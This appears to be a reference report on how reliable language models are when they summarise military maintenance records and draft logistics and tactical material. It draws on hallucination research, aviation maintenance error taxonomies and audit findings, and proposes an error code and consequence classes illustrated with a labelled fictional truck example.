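# Reliability of Language Models in Military Maintenance Records, Logistics Plans and Tactical Advice

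## The records, the tools and why language models make mistakes

Armed forces keep written records of which equipment broke, who examined it, which part went in and who signed for the repair. Staffs use those records to order parts, plan supply and judge which units can fight. Since 2024 soldiers and civilian staff have had official access to language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and produce text by predicting what comes next. These models summarise records, draft plans and suggest ways to carry out a military task. Their output reads fluently even when it is wrong, and the harm a wrong sentence does depends on who acts on it next. The US Army's paperwork for a broken vehicle shows who that might be.

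### One fault on its way through the records

A sample *Equipment Inspection and Maintenance Worksheet* in a U.S. Army training course lists four faults that a private found during an inspection. The private fixed the low oil, low fuel and loose battery cables on the spot. The crew could not repair the fourth fault, which is recorded as "hairline crack in engine housing" with the word "support" beside it.

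Soldiers record equipment faults by hand on DA Form 2404, whose computer-printed counterpart is DA Form 5988-E. The U.S. Army's *Hip-Pocket Guide* describes how a unit handles a fault. The crew notes it during routine checks, which follow the technical manual, the approved instructions for operating, inspecting and repairing that piece of equipment. A maintenance supervisor verifies the requirement and assigns a mechanic, who confirms that the fault exists. A clerk then enters it into the Global Combat Support System–Army (GCSS-Army), the Army's logistics database, and orders the parts. When they arrive, the mechanic fits them, the supervisor inspects the repair, the clerk records it, and the system generates the dispatch form that the vehicle needs before it can leave the motor pool.

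The work order is the database entry for the job. It records the reported fault, the diagnosis, the parts, the action taken and the sign-off. It also carries a purchase request, which goes to budget staffs who will not have seen the engine. According to From the Green Notebook's *The Leader's Guide to Creating a Daily Maintenance Battle Rhythm* (2020), these staffs, at brigade, division and corps, validate and fund the request before it appears in the unit's order status report.

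Most of the people who use a maintenance record will not see the vehicle it describes. *How To* (Arnett, 2025), a battalion maintenance officer's advice to new platoon leaders, explains that a unit cannot order a part until the fault appears on its equipment status report, a listing in GCSS-Army. Company and battalion maintenance meetings work from what the platoons report, and commanders use dispatches to verify that a vehicle is fully mission capable. Higher up, the U.S. Army Reserve Command's *Army Reserve Materiel Maintenance Management* (2021) directs units to take equipment data from a system that GCSS-Army feeds and enter it in the unit status report, the periodic statement of a unit's readiness. By then, a fault such as a cracked housing appears as one fewer vehicle in a count.

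Very small errors can disrupt maintenance. Arnett describes a five-character code in the parts manuals whose third character shows who may replace a part, with C for the crew and F for the unit's mechanics. If that letter is wrong, the job goes to the wrong people. A wrong odometer reading can trigger a service too early, and a part put on the wrong vehicle leaves the one that needed it waiting.

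Maintenance records also lag behind the actual condition of vehicles. *Digital PMCS* (Parker and Cleversley, 2021) describes how paper sheets travel by supply convoy between scattered crews and the maintenance section, leaving commanders with a word-of-mouth count of working vehicles that differs from the database. *Combined Arms Battalion Maintenance* (The Company Leader, 2020), which draws on eight training rotations, also found paper forms too slow for the pace of operations. Some entries are wrong as well. *Show Me the Data!* (Reed, 2026) reports that 10,627 of 14,123 Army maintainers had entered their timesheets improperly in November 2025. Soldiers may well take more care over recording a cracked engine than their hours, but a model that summarises GCSS-Army perfectly will still reproduce any late or wrong entries.

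### Why the services want help

The case for these tools starts with broken equipment and a shortage of people to fix it. *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, covered 18 types of Army and Marine Corps ground vehicle. The share of vehicles fit for a mission had fallen since 2015 for 16 of the types, and none of the Army types met the Army's 90 percent goal in fiscal year 2024. Officials said that missing parts and out-of-date technical data were problems for all 18 types, and that a shortage of skilled maintainers was a problem for many.

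Staffing has not improved since. GAO's *Air Force Readiness* (2026) found growing delays at the three depots that overhaul Air Force aircraft. These depots compete with private firms for mechanics and engineers. GAO's *Army Depot Maintenance* (2026) found that two Army vehicle depots had fewer permanent and term employees in 2025 than in 2021. In May 2026, Patrick Kelleher, the Pentagon official for materiel readiness, told a panel that the workforce gap had "no short-term fix" (Luckenbaugh, *Pentagon Using AI to Address Weapon System Readiness Challenges*, 2026).

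In January 2026, the Air Force tested a digital replacement for its paper aircraft binders, and crew chiefs saved an estimated two to four hours a shift, according to DVIDS's *Rapid Sustainment Office demonstrates new digital binder application*. DVIDS attributes the saving to no longer making up and managing binders by hand, so the estimate reflects the time paper binders take and is little evidence of what a language model would add.

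A model could plausibly save some of those hours and help a new mechanic find the right page of a manual. It cannot produce a missing part or reverse a budget decision. Army depot overhauls fell from 1,278 in 2015 to 12 in 2024, after the Army chose to cut their funding. Two of the problems the GAO found also make the tools riskier to use. Where the technical data are out of date, a model that answers from them has no reliable source. Where experienced maintainers are scarce, fewer people in the workshop will notice a wrong answer.

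### The tools now in use

The Air Force Research Laboratory opened NIPRGPT, a chatbot on the military's unclassified network, in June 2024. *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that NIPRGPT had 80,000 users within three months and 700,000 by the time the Air Force closed it in December 2025. The Army built its own chatbot, CamoGPT, and in April 2025 blocked NIPRGPT from Army networks over cybersecurity and data concerns. The Army presented CamoGPT as more than a chatbot, and the magazine's *Air Force Eyes More Uses for AI* quotes a description of it as a platform for equipment maintenance, logistics and supply chains.

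GenAI.mil took their place. The Pentagon launched it on 9 December 2025 with Google's Gemini models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told every member of the department to use it daily. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* reported that the order came without formal training. Within about two months the platform had passed a million users, and all but one of the services had adopted it as their standard, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. DefenseScoop (2026) reported more than 1.2 million users in April, and CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) reported 1.3 million users and 57 million prompts in May.

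OpenAI announced in February that ChatGPT would join the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). The military version went live on 31 August for work with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not classified (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). The Pentagon announced a version of Grok the same day. By then the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*.

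DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, compared 1.5 million users in June with 80,000 users of AI in December. The December figure is hard to reconcile with NIPRGPT's 700,000 users, unless one figure is for active users and the other is for everyone who ever logged in. The 57 million prompts from 1.3 million users come to about 44 each in more than five months, so many people have tried the platform, but the average user has not used it much.

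Three uses matter for this reference, and they are at different stages.

- **Maintenance records.** A maintenance warrant officer in the 82nd Airborne Division built tools in the Maven Smart System, a data platform that includes language models, to give commanders a live picture of personnel and equipment. DefenseScoop's *An 82nd Airborne unit built its own AI tools* reports that brigade staff have begun to use them too. Army medical maintainers have trained to use models in quality audits, where, according to Lovelace (2026), in *Army medical maintainers embrace AI to boost efficiency and readiness*, the instructor warned that such models are "built to please". The Army also has an AI-Assisted Maintenance tool for questions about manuals.
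- **Logistics plans.** The Pentagon's announcement of Grok lists supply-chain management among its purposes, and a person familiar with OpenAI's side told Quiroz-Gutierrez that logistics was among the document-heavy work ChatGPT could help with. Both are statements about intended use.
- **Tactical advice.** A Space Force squadron commander said in 2025 that NIPRGPT had "helped tremendously in mission planning", and the Air Force has run planning experiments with AI. Among early GenAI.mil users, an infantry corporal wrote standing procedures for a whole company with the model's help. A reservist who used it for 60-day training plans found the results fine but short on doctrinal terms.

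Most of the early GenAI.mil uses that DefenseScoop heard about were administrative. But troops were already asking about next steps, such as using it for a rifle range's risk assessment, and about who would be responsible for a mistake that nobody caught.

### How a language model comes to state a falsehood

A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next piece of text, choosing one, adding it and repeating. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing until its probabilities closely match that writing. Neither process checks whether a statement is true. "Tighten to 35 foot-pounds" and "tighten to 53 foot-pounds" are equally good English, and a model that has learned the style of technical manuals can write either one in the same confident tone.

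Better training text would not remove the problem. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a model which predicts text well should fabricate, that is, state things nothing in its sources supports, even under ideal conditions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, generalised the result. They begin with an easier task, sorting plausible statements into valid ones and errors. Any language model can double as a sorter: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Test the sorter on an even mix of valid statements and errors, and call its failure rate err_iiv ("is it valid"). The rate at which the model itself generates errors, err, then satisfies

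err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

|V| is the number of valid statements, and the ratio is tiny when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are out of line with the training text at that threshold. Ordinary training drives it down, because a model with a large δ could improve its training score by simple rescaling. What remains is that a model generates errors at no less than roughly twice the rate at which it fails to recognise them.

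That failure rate is bound to be high for some facts. No pattern links a person to a birthday, so a model can learn the date only if it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a freshly trained model to get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Serial numbers, lot numbers and delivery dates seem to be like birthdays in this respect.

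Developers train models further after this stage, partly to reduce such errors. For this later training, Kalai and colleagues focus on incentives rather than statistics. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and the tenth gives at most partial credit for "I don't know". Tuning a model to do well on such tests therefore teaches it to guess.

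Kalai and colleagues propose adding the scoring rule to each question, so that the model is told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1−t) points. A correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns zero. If t is 0.9, a mistake loses nine points, so a model with an 80 percent chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 from answering and does better to abstain. Under ordinary grading, the same guess has an expected score of 0.8. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of a mistake, but call this impractical for general benchmarks because harm depends on the application. An armed force that commissions a test for one tool knows the application, so it can set t high for a brake repair and lower for a first draft of a memo.

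The pretraining result is a proof, and its main assumption, that the training text contains no errors, favors the model. The grading argument shows that guessing raises scores on the usual tests, but not that the pursuit of test scores causes most of the fabrication left in finished models. Later work has largely accepted that grading rewards guessing but disputes how much fabrication this explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that grading amplifies fabrication but holds that fundamental limits and flawed data guarantee some baseline rate however models are graded. Kalai and colleagues deny that fabrication is inevitable, because a system with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never fabricate. The two positions are closer than they look, since that system avoids fabrication by declining nearly every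 question. In practice, a buyer needs to know how many questions a tool can decline before mechanics stop using it.

*I-CALM* (2026) notes that researchers now study abstention as a capability with its own metrics and benchmarks. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), on stated scoring rules in open models, distinguishes abstaining from following a threshold. A model that sometimes answers "I don't know" may still not follow the confidence level in its instructions, so a test has to check that separately.

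Retrieval, which means finding passages in a fixed set of documents and giving them to the model to answer from, makes fabrication much less likely. The model can read a torque value from the page instead of recalling it from training. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which retrieval reduced fabrication, but they do not regard it as a cure. When the search finds nothing useful, the model still tends to guess. A model can also contradict text in front of it. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, a model from 2025 answered two or three in ten separate trials. That model is long out of date, but the same kind of error, a detail altered between source and output, is the one to worry about when a model copies a part number.

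Accuracy also depends heavily on which documents the search covers. A defense official told DefenseScoop that earlier military tools worked well because units chose the documents themselves, while GenAI.mil at launch drew on stored web pages by default. The official called this "catastrophic for accuracy". Users could turn it off if they knew about the setting.

Kalai and colleagues' theory doesn't count omissions as errors, a weakness that matters more for maintenance than for trivia. They count an answer as an error if it contains a falsehood, and they treat leaving out a doubtful detail as an honest way to handle uncertainty. That may be right for a biography. But a summary of the private's inspection sheet could mention the oil, the fuel and the cables and leave out the cracked engine housing. It would contain no falsehood, and the vehicle would go out damaged.

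## Classifying errors by type and consequence

Testing for errors like the missing engine crack requires a name for each kind of error and a way to grade the harm it could do. Aviation investigators have classified mechanics' errors for decades. Their schemes describe well what went wrong in a job, and much of that description also fits language models, but their explanations, which rely on factors such as tiredness and intention, mostly don't.

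### How investigators sort human errors

James Reason, a British psychologist, sorted unsafe acts by what the person meant to do. A slip is a wrong action taken while carrying out a good plan. A lapse is a forgotten step. A mistake is a bad plan carried out as intended. A violation is a deliberate departure from the rules, usually to get the job finished.

Hobbs (2008), in *An Overview of Human Factors in Aviation Maintenance*, builds on Reason's work with examples of maintenance errors. A helicopter mechanic made a slip by wiping up some oil without thinking, and the engine sucked in the rag. In 1990 a British Airways shift manager chose bolts for a new windscreen by comparing them with a bolt from the old one, which he assumed was correct. Most of the bolts he fitted were about 0.66 mm too thin, and the windscreen blew out as the aircraft climbed. He had fitted the bolts he meant to fit,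 so this was a mistake rather than a slip.

To tell these apart, Hobbs suggests that an investigator imagine what the person would have said on noticing the error. "I forgot" points to a lapse, and "nobody follows that procedure" to a violation. The remedy depends on the type of error. A mechanic who forgot a step may need a reminder on the job card, while one who misunderstood it may need training.

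Boeing's *Maintenance Event Decision Aid (MEDA) User's Guide* (2022) describes a procedure for investigating an event, such as a flight delay or a damaged aircraft, to which a mechanic or inspector contributed. The investigator records the failure in plain terms ("part installed in the wrong location") without having to classify it as a slip or a lapse, then interviews the person who did the work and goes through ten groups of contributing factors, including information, tools, lighting and supervision. The interview also covers what would have prevented the event, on the theory that the mechanic knows this best. Airlines that tested the process found about four contributing factors for each error. Boeing estimates that management controls 80 to 90 percent of such factors.

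MEDA also has a category for failures of control and paperwork, which is the closest to the subject of this report. Boeing's examples include a decimal point in the wrong place, oil quantities that a mechanic transposed in the log, a reference to the wrong section of the manual, a task card from the wrong revision, and a repair that nobody wrote down. In one example, a mechanic entered the fuel-oil heat exchanger for replacement when the air-oil heat exchanger was the faulty one. A language model could make any of these errors except failing to write down a repair, though it could lose the record of one.

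The US Navy extended a classification it had developed for aircrew errors to cover maintainers. The resulting Human Factors Analysis and Classification System–Maintenance Extension (HFACS-ME) sorts the causes of a mishap into the maintainer's actions, the maintainer's condition, working conditions and supervision. Each group has finer divisions. For example, inflating a tire to the pressure for a different aircraft is an error in applying a rule, and a manual that leaves out a step is a supervisory condition called inadequate documentation.

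An investigator uses HFACS-ME by giving each cause in a report a code, so that a command can add up the codes over many reports. This works only if two people give the same cause the same code. Schmidt, Figlock and Teeters (1999), in *Human Factors Analysis of Naval Transport Aircraft Maintenance*, had two officers code 124 reports separately and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by luck:

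kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The two officers' classifications agreed with a kappa of roughly 0.78, which Schmidt and colleagues call excellent. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so coders who agree on 82 percent of cases when chance would give 20 percent have a kappa of 0.62/0.80, or about 0.78. The officers found 263 causes, about two per report. Outside rework facilities accounted for 33 of the reports, and supervisory conditions were the main category in 30 of those. Among the other 91 reports, the maintainers' own acts were the most common category, and most of the errors were omissions or incomplete procedures. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that the reports understated maintainers' conditions and cramped workspaces, so the totals partly reflect what investigators chose to record.

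The Navy also applied the scheme to 470 maintenance mishaps, as described in Schmidt, Figlock and Schmorrow's *Assessing Naval Aviation Maintenance Safety Error Reporting, Data Management, and Trend Analysis* (2000). According to Boeing, about 80 percent of the mishaps involved an error and about 40 percent a violation, so some involved both. All the US services now share a related scheme, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022).

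The "Dirty Dozen" is the simplest of the four schemes. Gordon Dupont drew it up at Transport Canada in 1993 for training mechanics. It lists twelve conditions that lead to errors: lack of communication, complacency, lack of knowledge, distraction, lack of teamwork, fatigue, lack of resources, pressure, lack of assertiveness, stress, lack of awareness, and norms, meaning the habits of the workplace. It does not classify the errors themselves. Investigators can use it as a quick checklist of causes, but it gives no rules for deciding whether a condition was present, and "lack of awareness" could describe nearly any accident.

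### Which conditions go with which errors

In late 1998, what is now the Australian Transport Safety Bureau sent a survey to about 4,600 licensed aircraft maintenance engineers. Its report, ATSB (2001), covers 610 incidents that the engineers described. Hobbs and Williamson (2003), in *Associations between errors and contributing factors in aircraft maintenance*, analyzed 619 incidents, apparently from the same survey. They found that the actions of maintenance staff played a part in 96 percent of them, and that each type of error was associated with its own set of conditions, notably memory lapses with fatigue and rule violations with time pressure.

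| Type of error | Share of errors and other events | Conditions that most often went with it |
|---|---|---|
| Memory lapse | 18% | Time pressure, then fatigue |
| Shortcut in a procedure | 16% | Time pressure, then poor equipment |
| Slip | 13% | Poor equipment, fatigue |
| Mistake from lack of knowledge | 12% | Poor training |
| Mistake in applying a rule | 11% | Poor procedures, poor coordination, an earlier error |
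| Correct work with a bad result | 4% | Poor procedures, poor coordination |

Lapses were almost twice as common in incidents that involved fatigue as in incidents overall. This is only an association, and the engineers chose which incidents to report. Only 29 percent of those who received the survey returned it, and nearly half of the incidents were more than a year old. An engineer who forgot an oil cap may also be readier to blame a long shift than carelessness. Still, the pattern is plausible, and a buyer can expect more bad records from night shifts and from the last hours before a deadline. Work orders from those periods deserve extra scrutiny, whether or not a model reads them.

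### What carries over to a language model

Categories that describe the error itself apply easily to language models. Hobbs distinguishes omissions, commissions (doing something that should not have been done) and errors of timing or precision. A model's summary can leave out a fault, add one or get a number wrong, and a reader can find these errors by comparing the summary with its source, without knowing why they happened.

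Reason's categories do not carry over to language models, because they depend on what someone intended. It is of little use to ask whether a model forgot the cracked housing or chose to skip it. If asked, the model will generate a plausible explanation by the same process that produced the omission. Fatigue does not affect the model, but it can still affect a summary through the work orders, since Hobbs puts the peak for mechanics' memory lapses at around 3 to 4 a.m. Fatigue, pressure and complacency also affect whoever checks the model's output, and the Dirty Dozen remains a fair checklist for that person.

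Some workplace conditions that lead to human error have close counterparts for language models. In one of the Australian incidents, an engineer serviced an aircraft exactly as the manual instructed, but the manual contained an error. The manufacturer had corrected it in a bulletin that the company had not issued to its staff. A model that copies perfectly from a superseded manual would repeat its mistakes in the same way. Neither retraining the engineer nor using a better model would prevent this kind of error.

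The largest difference from human error is that a model can produce a false record that reads like a true one. People make false records too, and more than 30 percent of the engineers in the Australian survey admitted signing off a task before it was complete. But an engineer who signs early usually knows which job is unfinished. Human errors are also often omissions. In 1991 mechanics in Texas took screws out of the tail of a Brasilia airliner, their shift ended, and nobody recorded that the work had begun. The next shift signed the aircraft back into service, and 14 people died when part of the tail came off in flight. Someone may notice a blank in the paperwork, but a model can fill it with "replaced brake chamber, checked for leaks", a date and a part number for a job that nobody did.

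Errors can also repeat. In 1983, two Eastern Airlines mechanics changed the chip detectors, small magnetic plugs that collect metal particles from the oil, on all three engines of one aircraft. Each assumed that the new plugs came with rubber seals fitted, but they did not, and all three engines lost their oil on the same flight. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. Boeing notes that most regulators now forbid the same maintenance task on both engines of a twin-engine aircraft before a long-range flight. A brigade that uses one model for all its battalions has a similar weakness, because a bad setting or an old document affects every battalion's summaries at once.

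### A joint error code

The coding scheme below has six types of error. It applies to records written by people as well as output from models, so a tester can compare a tool with the clerk whose work it would take over. Boeing's misplaced decimal point, for instance, is an alteration.

| Code | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Nothing in the sources supports the statement | An oil analysis that no record mentions |
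| Omission | The output lacks something it should contain | A cracked engine housing missing from a list of faults |
| Alteration | A fact from the source has changed on the way | "Do not tow" becomes "tow" |
| Wrong equipment version | The fact is right for another model or serial number | The tire pressure for a different aircraft |
| Outdated source | The fact comes from a superseded document or record | A service interval from an old manual |
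| False closure of an open fault | The output presents an unrepaired fault as repaired | "Part ordered" becomes "part fitted" |

Wrong equipment version, outdated source and false closure are special cases of fabrication, omission or alteration. They have separate codes because each has a different remedy. Preventing version errors requires specifying in the search which truck the question is about. Whoever maintains the document collection has to deal with outdated sources. A program can catch many false closures before anyone reads the output by comparing it with the status field in the logistics database.

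A coder should give each error the most specific code that fits. Two people should code separately, as the Navy officers did, and take their disagreements to a third. A low kappa usually means that the definitions need work. An error that the model copied faithfully from a false work order gets no code, because the mistake was already in the record. An error that comes from an outdated manual counts against the tool, because somebody chose to put that manual in the tool's collection. An error of any of the six types is serious if it would change a repair, supply or tactical decision.

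### Two failures without AI

The code records what kind of error occurred but not how serious it is. Two well-documented failures, neither involving AI, help set a scale for seriousness.

On 10 July 2017, a Marine Corps KC-130T, a tanker and transport aircraft, was flying at 20,000 feet over Mississippi when a propeller blade broke off and cut through the fuselage. The aircraft came apart in the air, killing all 16 people on board. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Command Investigation into the Class A Aviation Mishap* (2018) traced the break to the blade's last overhaul, in 2011, at the Warner Robins Air Logistics Complex, an Air Force depot in Georgia. Technicians there were supposed to find and remove any corrosion before applying a protective coating. The investigators found the coating inside the corrosion pits, which showed that the pits had formed first.

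The corrosion started a crack, which by 2017 had grown through 64 percent of the wall of the blade's shank. Nothing was visible from the outside. Navy rules required an eddy current inspection, which finds flaws in metal using small electric currents, but the depot did not do these inspections in 2011. The Air Force did not require them for its own blades, and only about 5 percent of the blades the depot handled belonged to the Navy or Marine Corps.

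The investigators attributed the missed corrosion to non-compliance with published procedures. The mix of work suggests that technicians may have treated a Navy blade like the Air Force blades they handled every day, which would be a wrong equipment version in the joint code. Returning the corroded blade to service as overhauled was in effect a false closure. The depot kept work documents for only two years, so the paperwork that should have recorded any corrosion was past its retention date by the time of the crash. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported that 12 of the aircraft's 16 blades had corrosion that the overhaul should have detected, so this was not a single lapse by one technician.

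In the other case, which began with a label, a Defense Logistics Agency warehouse at Hill Air Force Base, Utah, sent Taiwan what its staff believed were four helicopter batteries in August 2006. The containers held classified fuse assemblies from the nose cones of Minuteman III nuclear missiles, with no nuclear material in them. According to Randolph's *DOD officials identify error in shipment to Taiwan*, the assemblies had come to the warehouse from a Wyoming missile base in March 2005.

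The defense secretary appointed Admiral Kirkland Donald to investigate. In *Investigation into the Shipment of Sensitive Missile Components to Taiwan*, Donald (2008) found that warehouse receiving staff did not open containers to identify the contents when stock-number markings were missing, although the rules required it. Staff also stored items in packaging with labels unrelated to the contents. Errors like these contributed to the shipment. The Air Force and the logistics agency tracked such parts only through the supply system and had no separate inventory to compare it against, so a wrong identity went unchallenged once it was in the system.

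Taiwan did complain, but the agency that received the discrepancy report in January 2007 did not resolve it until March 2008. Meanwhile, it authorized disposal of the items without identifying them. Officials in Washington had thought the complaint was about the wrong sort of battery, according to Dawn's *US N-missile fuses sent to Taiwan by mistake*. The assemblies spent about 17 months under Taiwanese military control before the United States got all four back. Another one then turned up in unclassified storage under a different battery's stock number. In the joint code, the wrong identity is an alteration, and this one was unusually persistent because even Taiwan's complaint did not get it corrected.

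### Consequence classes

The blade killed 16 people, while the fuses hurt nobody and could be returned. Both errors went unnoticed for a long time. These cases suggest three questions to ask about an error.

| Question | Score |
|---|---|
| How bad is the worst credible result? | 1 for lost time or money; 2 for serious damage, a failed mission or sensitive material in the wrong hands; 3 for death or serious injury |
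| Would a routine later check find the error in time? | 0 for probably; 1 for probably not |
| When the error comes to light, can someone still put it right? | 0 for yes; 1 for no |

The sum is the consequence class, except that totals of 4 and 5 both count as class 4. Each use of the tool takes the class of the worst error the tool could credibly make in that use. Uses in higher classes need more testing and review.

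The propeller blade scores 3 + 1 + 1, which puts it in class 4. The actual outcome of the Taiwan shipment scores 2 + 1 + 0, which is class 3, but it could easily have been worse. Someone might have followed the disposal instructions, or taken an assembly apart and copied it, and nobody could have undone that. Because the class depends on the worst credible result, a tool that identifies missile parts belongs in class 4 even though the real incident ended fairly well.

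The person who reviews the model's output does not count as a later check, because the class determines how good that review has to be. Counting the reviewer could put a risky use in a low class. The manual is also a weaker safeguard than it looks. Ha, Islam and colleagues (2026) note in *Reducing Technician Search Burden* that some technicians start work without fully reading the manual because finding the right passage takes so long. A technician who already has a quick answer from a model has even less reason to check the manual.

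Adding up ranks like this is crude, and two officers could reasonably score the same error differently. The exercise is meant to make them answer the three questions separately. Class 1 errors are also worth recording. Boeing cites Navy data in which low-cost, harmless events had the same contributing factors as costly ones.

### One truck, eight entries and six errors

The truck in this example is fictional. It is a model A2, which takes some different parts from the older A1. The tool can search the truck's work orders and a collection of technical manuals that still includes an old edition alongside the current one.

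| Line | Date | Fault or service | Action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March | Oil change due | Changed oil and filter at 21,400 miles | Closed |
| 2 | 5 March | Left rear brake chamber leaks air | Confirmed leak, ordered part | Open |
| 3 | 9 March | Right front tire worn | Replaced tire, tightened wheel nuts to 450 foot-pounds | Closed |
| 4 | 12 March | Wiper blade torn | Replaced blade | Closed |
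| 5 | 16 March | Lower coolant hose leaks | Ordered A2 hose, part 4417 | Open |
| 6 | 18 March | Headlight out | Replaced bulb | Closed |
| 7 | 20 March | Steering has too much play | Requested inspection; do not drive | Open |
| 8 | 24 March | Brake chamber, see line 2 | Received part, not yet fitted | Open |

A supervisor asks for a summary of the truck's condition and gets five sentences:

1. Mechanics changed the oil and filter on 3 March, and the next change is due at 27,400 miles.
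2. They replaced the right front tire on 9 March and tightened the wheel nuts to 540 foot-pounds.
3. The lower coolant hose is leaking, and a new one, part 4410, is on order.
4. They fitted a new left rear brake chamber on 24 March.
5. A road test on 26 March showed no other faults.

This summary contains an error of each type, so a real one would probably be more accurate. The three columns before the class give the scores for severity, for being missed by later checks, and for being discovered too late.

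| Error | Code | Severity | Missed | Too late | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next oil change at 27,400 miles | Outdated source | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Wheel nuts at 540 foot-pounds | Alteration | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Hose part 4410 | Wrong equipment version | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Brake chamber fitted | False closure | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Road test on 26 March | Fabrication | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Steering fault missing | Omission | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

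The oil change interval comes from the old manual, which allowed 6,000 miles between changes. The current edition allows 3,000, so the next change is due at 24,400 miles. Running on old oil could damage the engine, but the logistics database schedules services independently and should flag this one in time.

The more specific code applies to the hose number because 4410 is a real part, the hose for the A1, although the error looks like an alteration, with only one digit different. If somebody orders it, a mechanic will find that it does not fit, and the truck will wait a few more days.

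The nuts on this truck are at the right torque, but a mechanic who takes 540 from the summary when fitting the next wheel could overstretch the studs. A later check would probably miss this, because a wrench set to 450 clicks at once on a nut that is already tighter than that, and the first sign could be a stud breaking on the road.

The driver has a chance to catch a leaking brake chamber, because the leak shows on the pressure gauge and drivers check the gauge before they leave. The false closure could still lead to a death, so it stays in class 3.

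The invented road test is worse than it looks because a supervisor who believes the truck passed has no reason to order a real one, which would have exposed the problems with the brakes and steering. The summary also omits the steering fault. Line 7 was the only thing keeping the truck parked, and a driver may not feel the play in the steering until the truck is moving.

The summary also leaves out the wiper and the headlight bulb, which count as omissions only if the instructions required them. If the instructions called for every open fault plus any work on the engine, brakes, steering or wheels, the summary can leave out these two closed jobs. Testers have to write such a rule down before they see any output, or they will argue about each missing line.

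The grades also depend on how people use the summary. If the supervisor uses it to decide whether the truck leaves the motor pool, the use is class 4. If a clerk only wants to know which parts are on order, nobody will rely on the summary to drive the truck, so the worst credible error is the wrong hose and the use is class 1.

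## Checking the records before a model reads them

The joint error code does not count mistakes that a model copies faithfully from a false work order. Such a mistake can still put a faulty truck on the road, and testing the model will not reveal it, because the output matches its source. A unit therefore needs to check its records before it tests a tool that reads them.

### Why maintenance text is hard to use

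Mechanics write work orders in a hurry, for colleagues who already know the equipment. A tutorial from the PHM Society (2023), an engineering society for equipment monitoring, includes the entries "leakage in the CO2 vlv" and "Pmp-01 Work Request per proc 343". Older text software could fail to connect "vlv" with "valve", and a routine cleaning step could delete "not". Current language models should interpret most abbreviations correctly, but they cannot determine what procedure 343 involves unless someone supplies it.

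Brundage, Sexton and colleagues (2021), in *Technical Language Processing*, argued that engineers have to adapt language software to maintenance text instead of using it off the shelf. They also describe the typical codes beside the text as inconsistent, incomplete, incorrect or missing.

Malyi, Shek and colleagues (2026), in *Wind Turbine Maintenance Log Labelling Framework*, measured several of these problems in 16,316 civilian records from 280 wind turbines. They had a recent OpenAI model read the technicians' notes and propose corrections. The code for the affected system was missing from 1,251 records, and the action field was empty in at least 1,350. One entry describes new pads for the main brake, but its action field is blank and its system heading is hydraulics. About 1,100 entries for the pitch system, which turns the blades, were filed under rotor blades or hydraulics because the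 code list had no pitch group. The model changed the type of maintenance in 24.5 percent of records, but that figure overstates the technicians' errors because the extract used only two types and the study used six.

A model can repair some of this, though the one tested proposed a high-confidence code for only 40 percent of the records that lacked one. One of the researchers checked 800 records against their text and approved 94.8 percent of the final system codes but only 77.5 percent of the failure modes. The standard was fairly lenient, because a label the model had left alone passed unless the text clearly contradicted it. A model this accurate can point an auditor to doubtful records but should not overwrite them, so its corrections belong in a separate field beside the original.

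Recorded dates can also be misleading. *The Impact of Data Quality on Maintenance Work Order Analysis* (Conte, Bolland and colleagues, 2021) examines ten years of heating and ventilation work orders at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Staff opened orders throughout the week, but 19,597 of the 21,107 had a Friday closing date, presumably because someone closed them in weekly batches. Correcting for the batches reduced the apparent median job length from 14 days to nine or ten.

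They also simulated missing records. Removing records at random made the average duration less certain but hardly changed it, while removing the rarest kinds of job changed it substantially. In practice, the gaps are unlikely to be random. Lukens, Naik and colleagues (2019) note in *Best Practices Framework for Improving Maintenance Data Quality* that many engineers hesitate to mark equipment as failed, and that unrecorded failures make it look more reliable than it is.

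### What auditors found in military records

The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) has found similar gaps in military data. Its *Audit of Storage and Maintenance of Marine Corps Prepositioned Equipment and Supplies* (2025) covers 647 items aboard the USNS Dahl, a ship that holds vehicles and supplies in the Pacific for use in a crisis. In a sample of 88 items, auditors found five vehicles leaking badly enough to drip, none of which had a repair request. They also reviewed records for 3,790 batteries. Of these, 3,175 had readings below the required voltage, and the contractors had documented no maintenance for 2,631 of those. The quality checks in the contract did not require officials to verify the maintenance records.

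A model could have picked out the weak batteries from the voltages in those records, but it could not have determined whether the contractors had neglected a battery or serviced it without recording the work.

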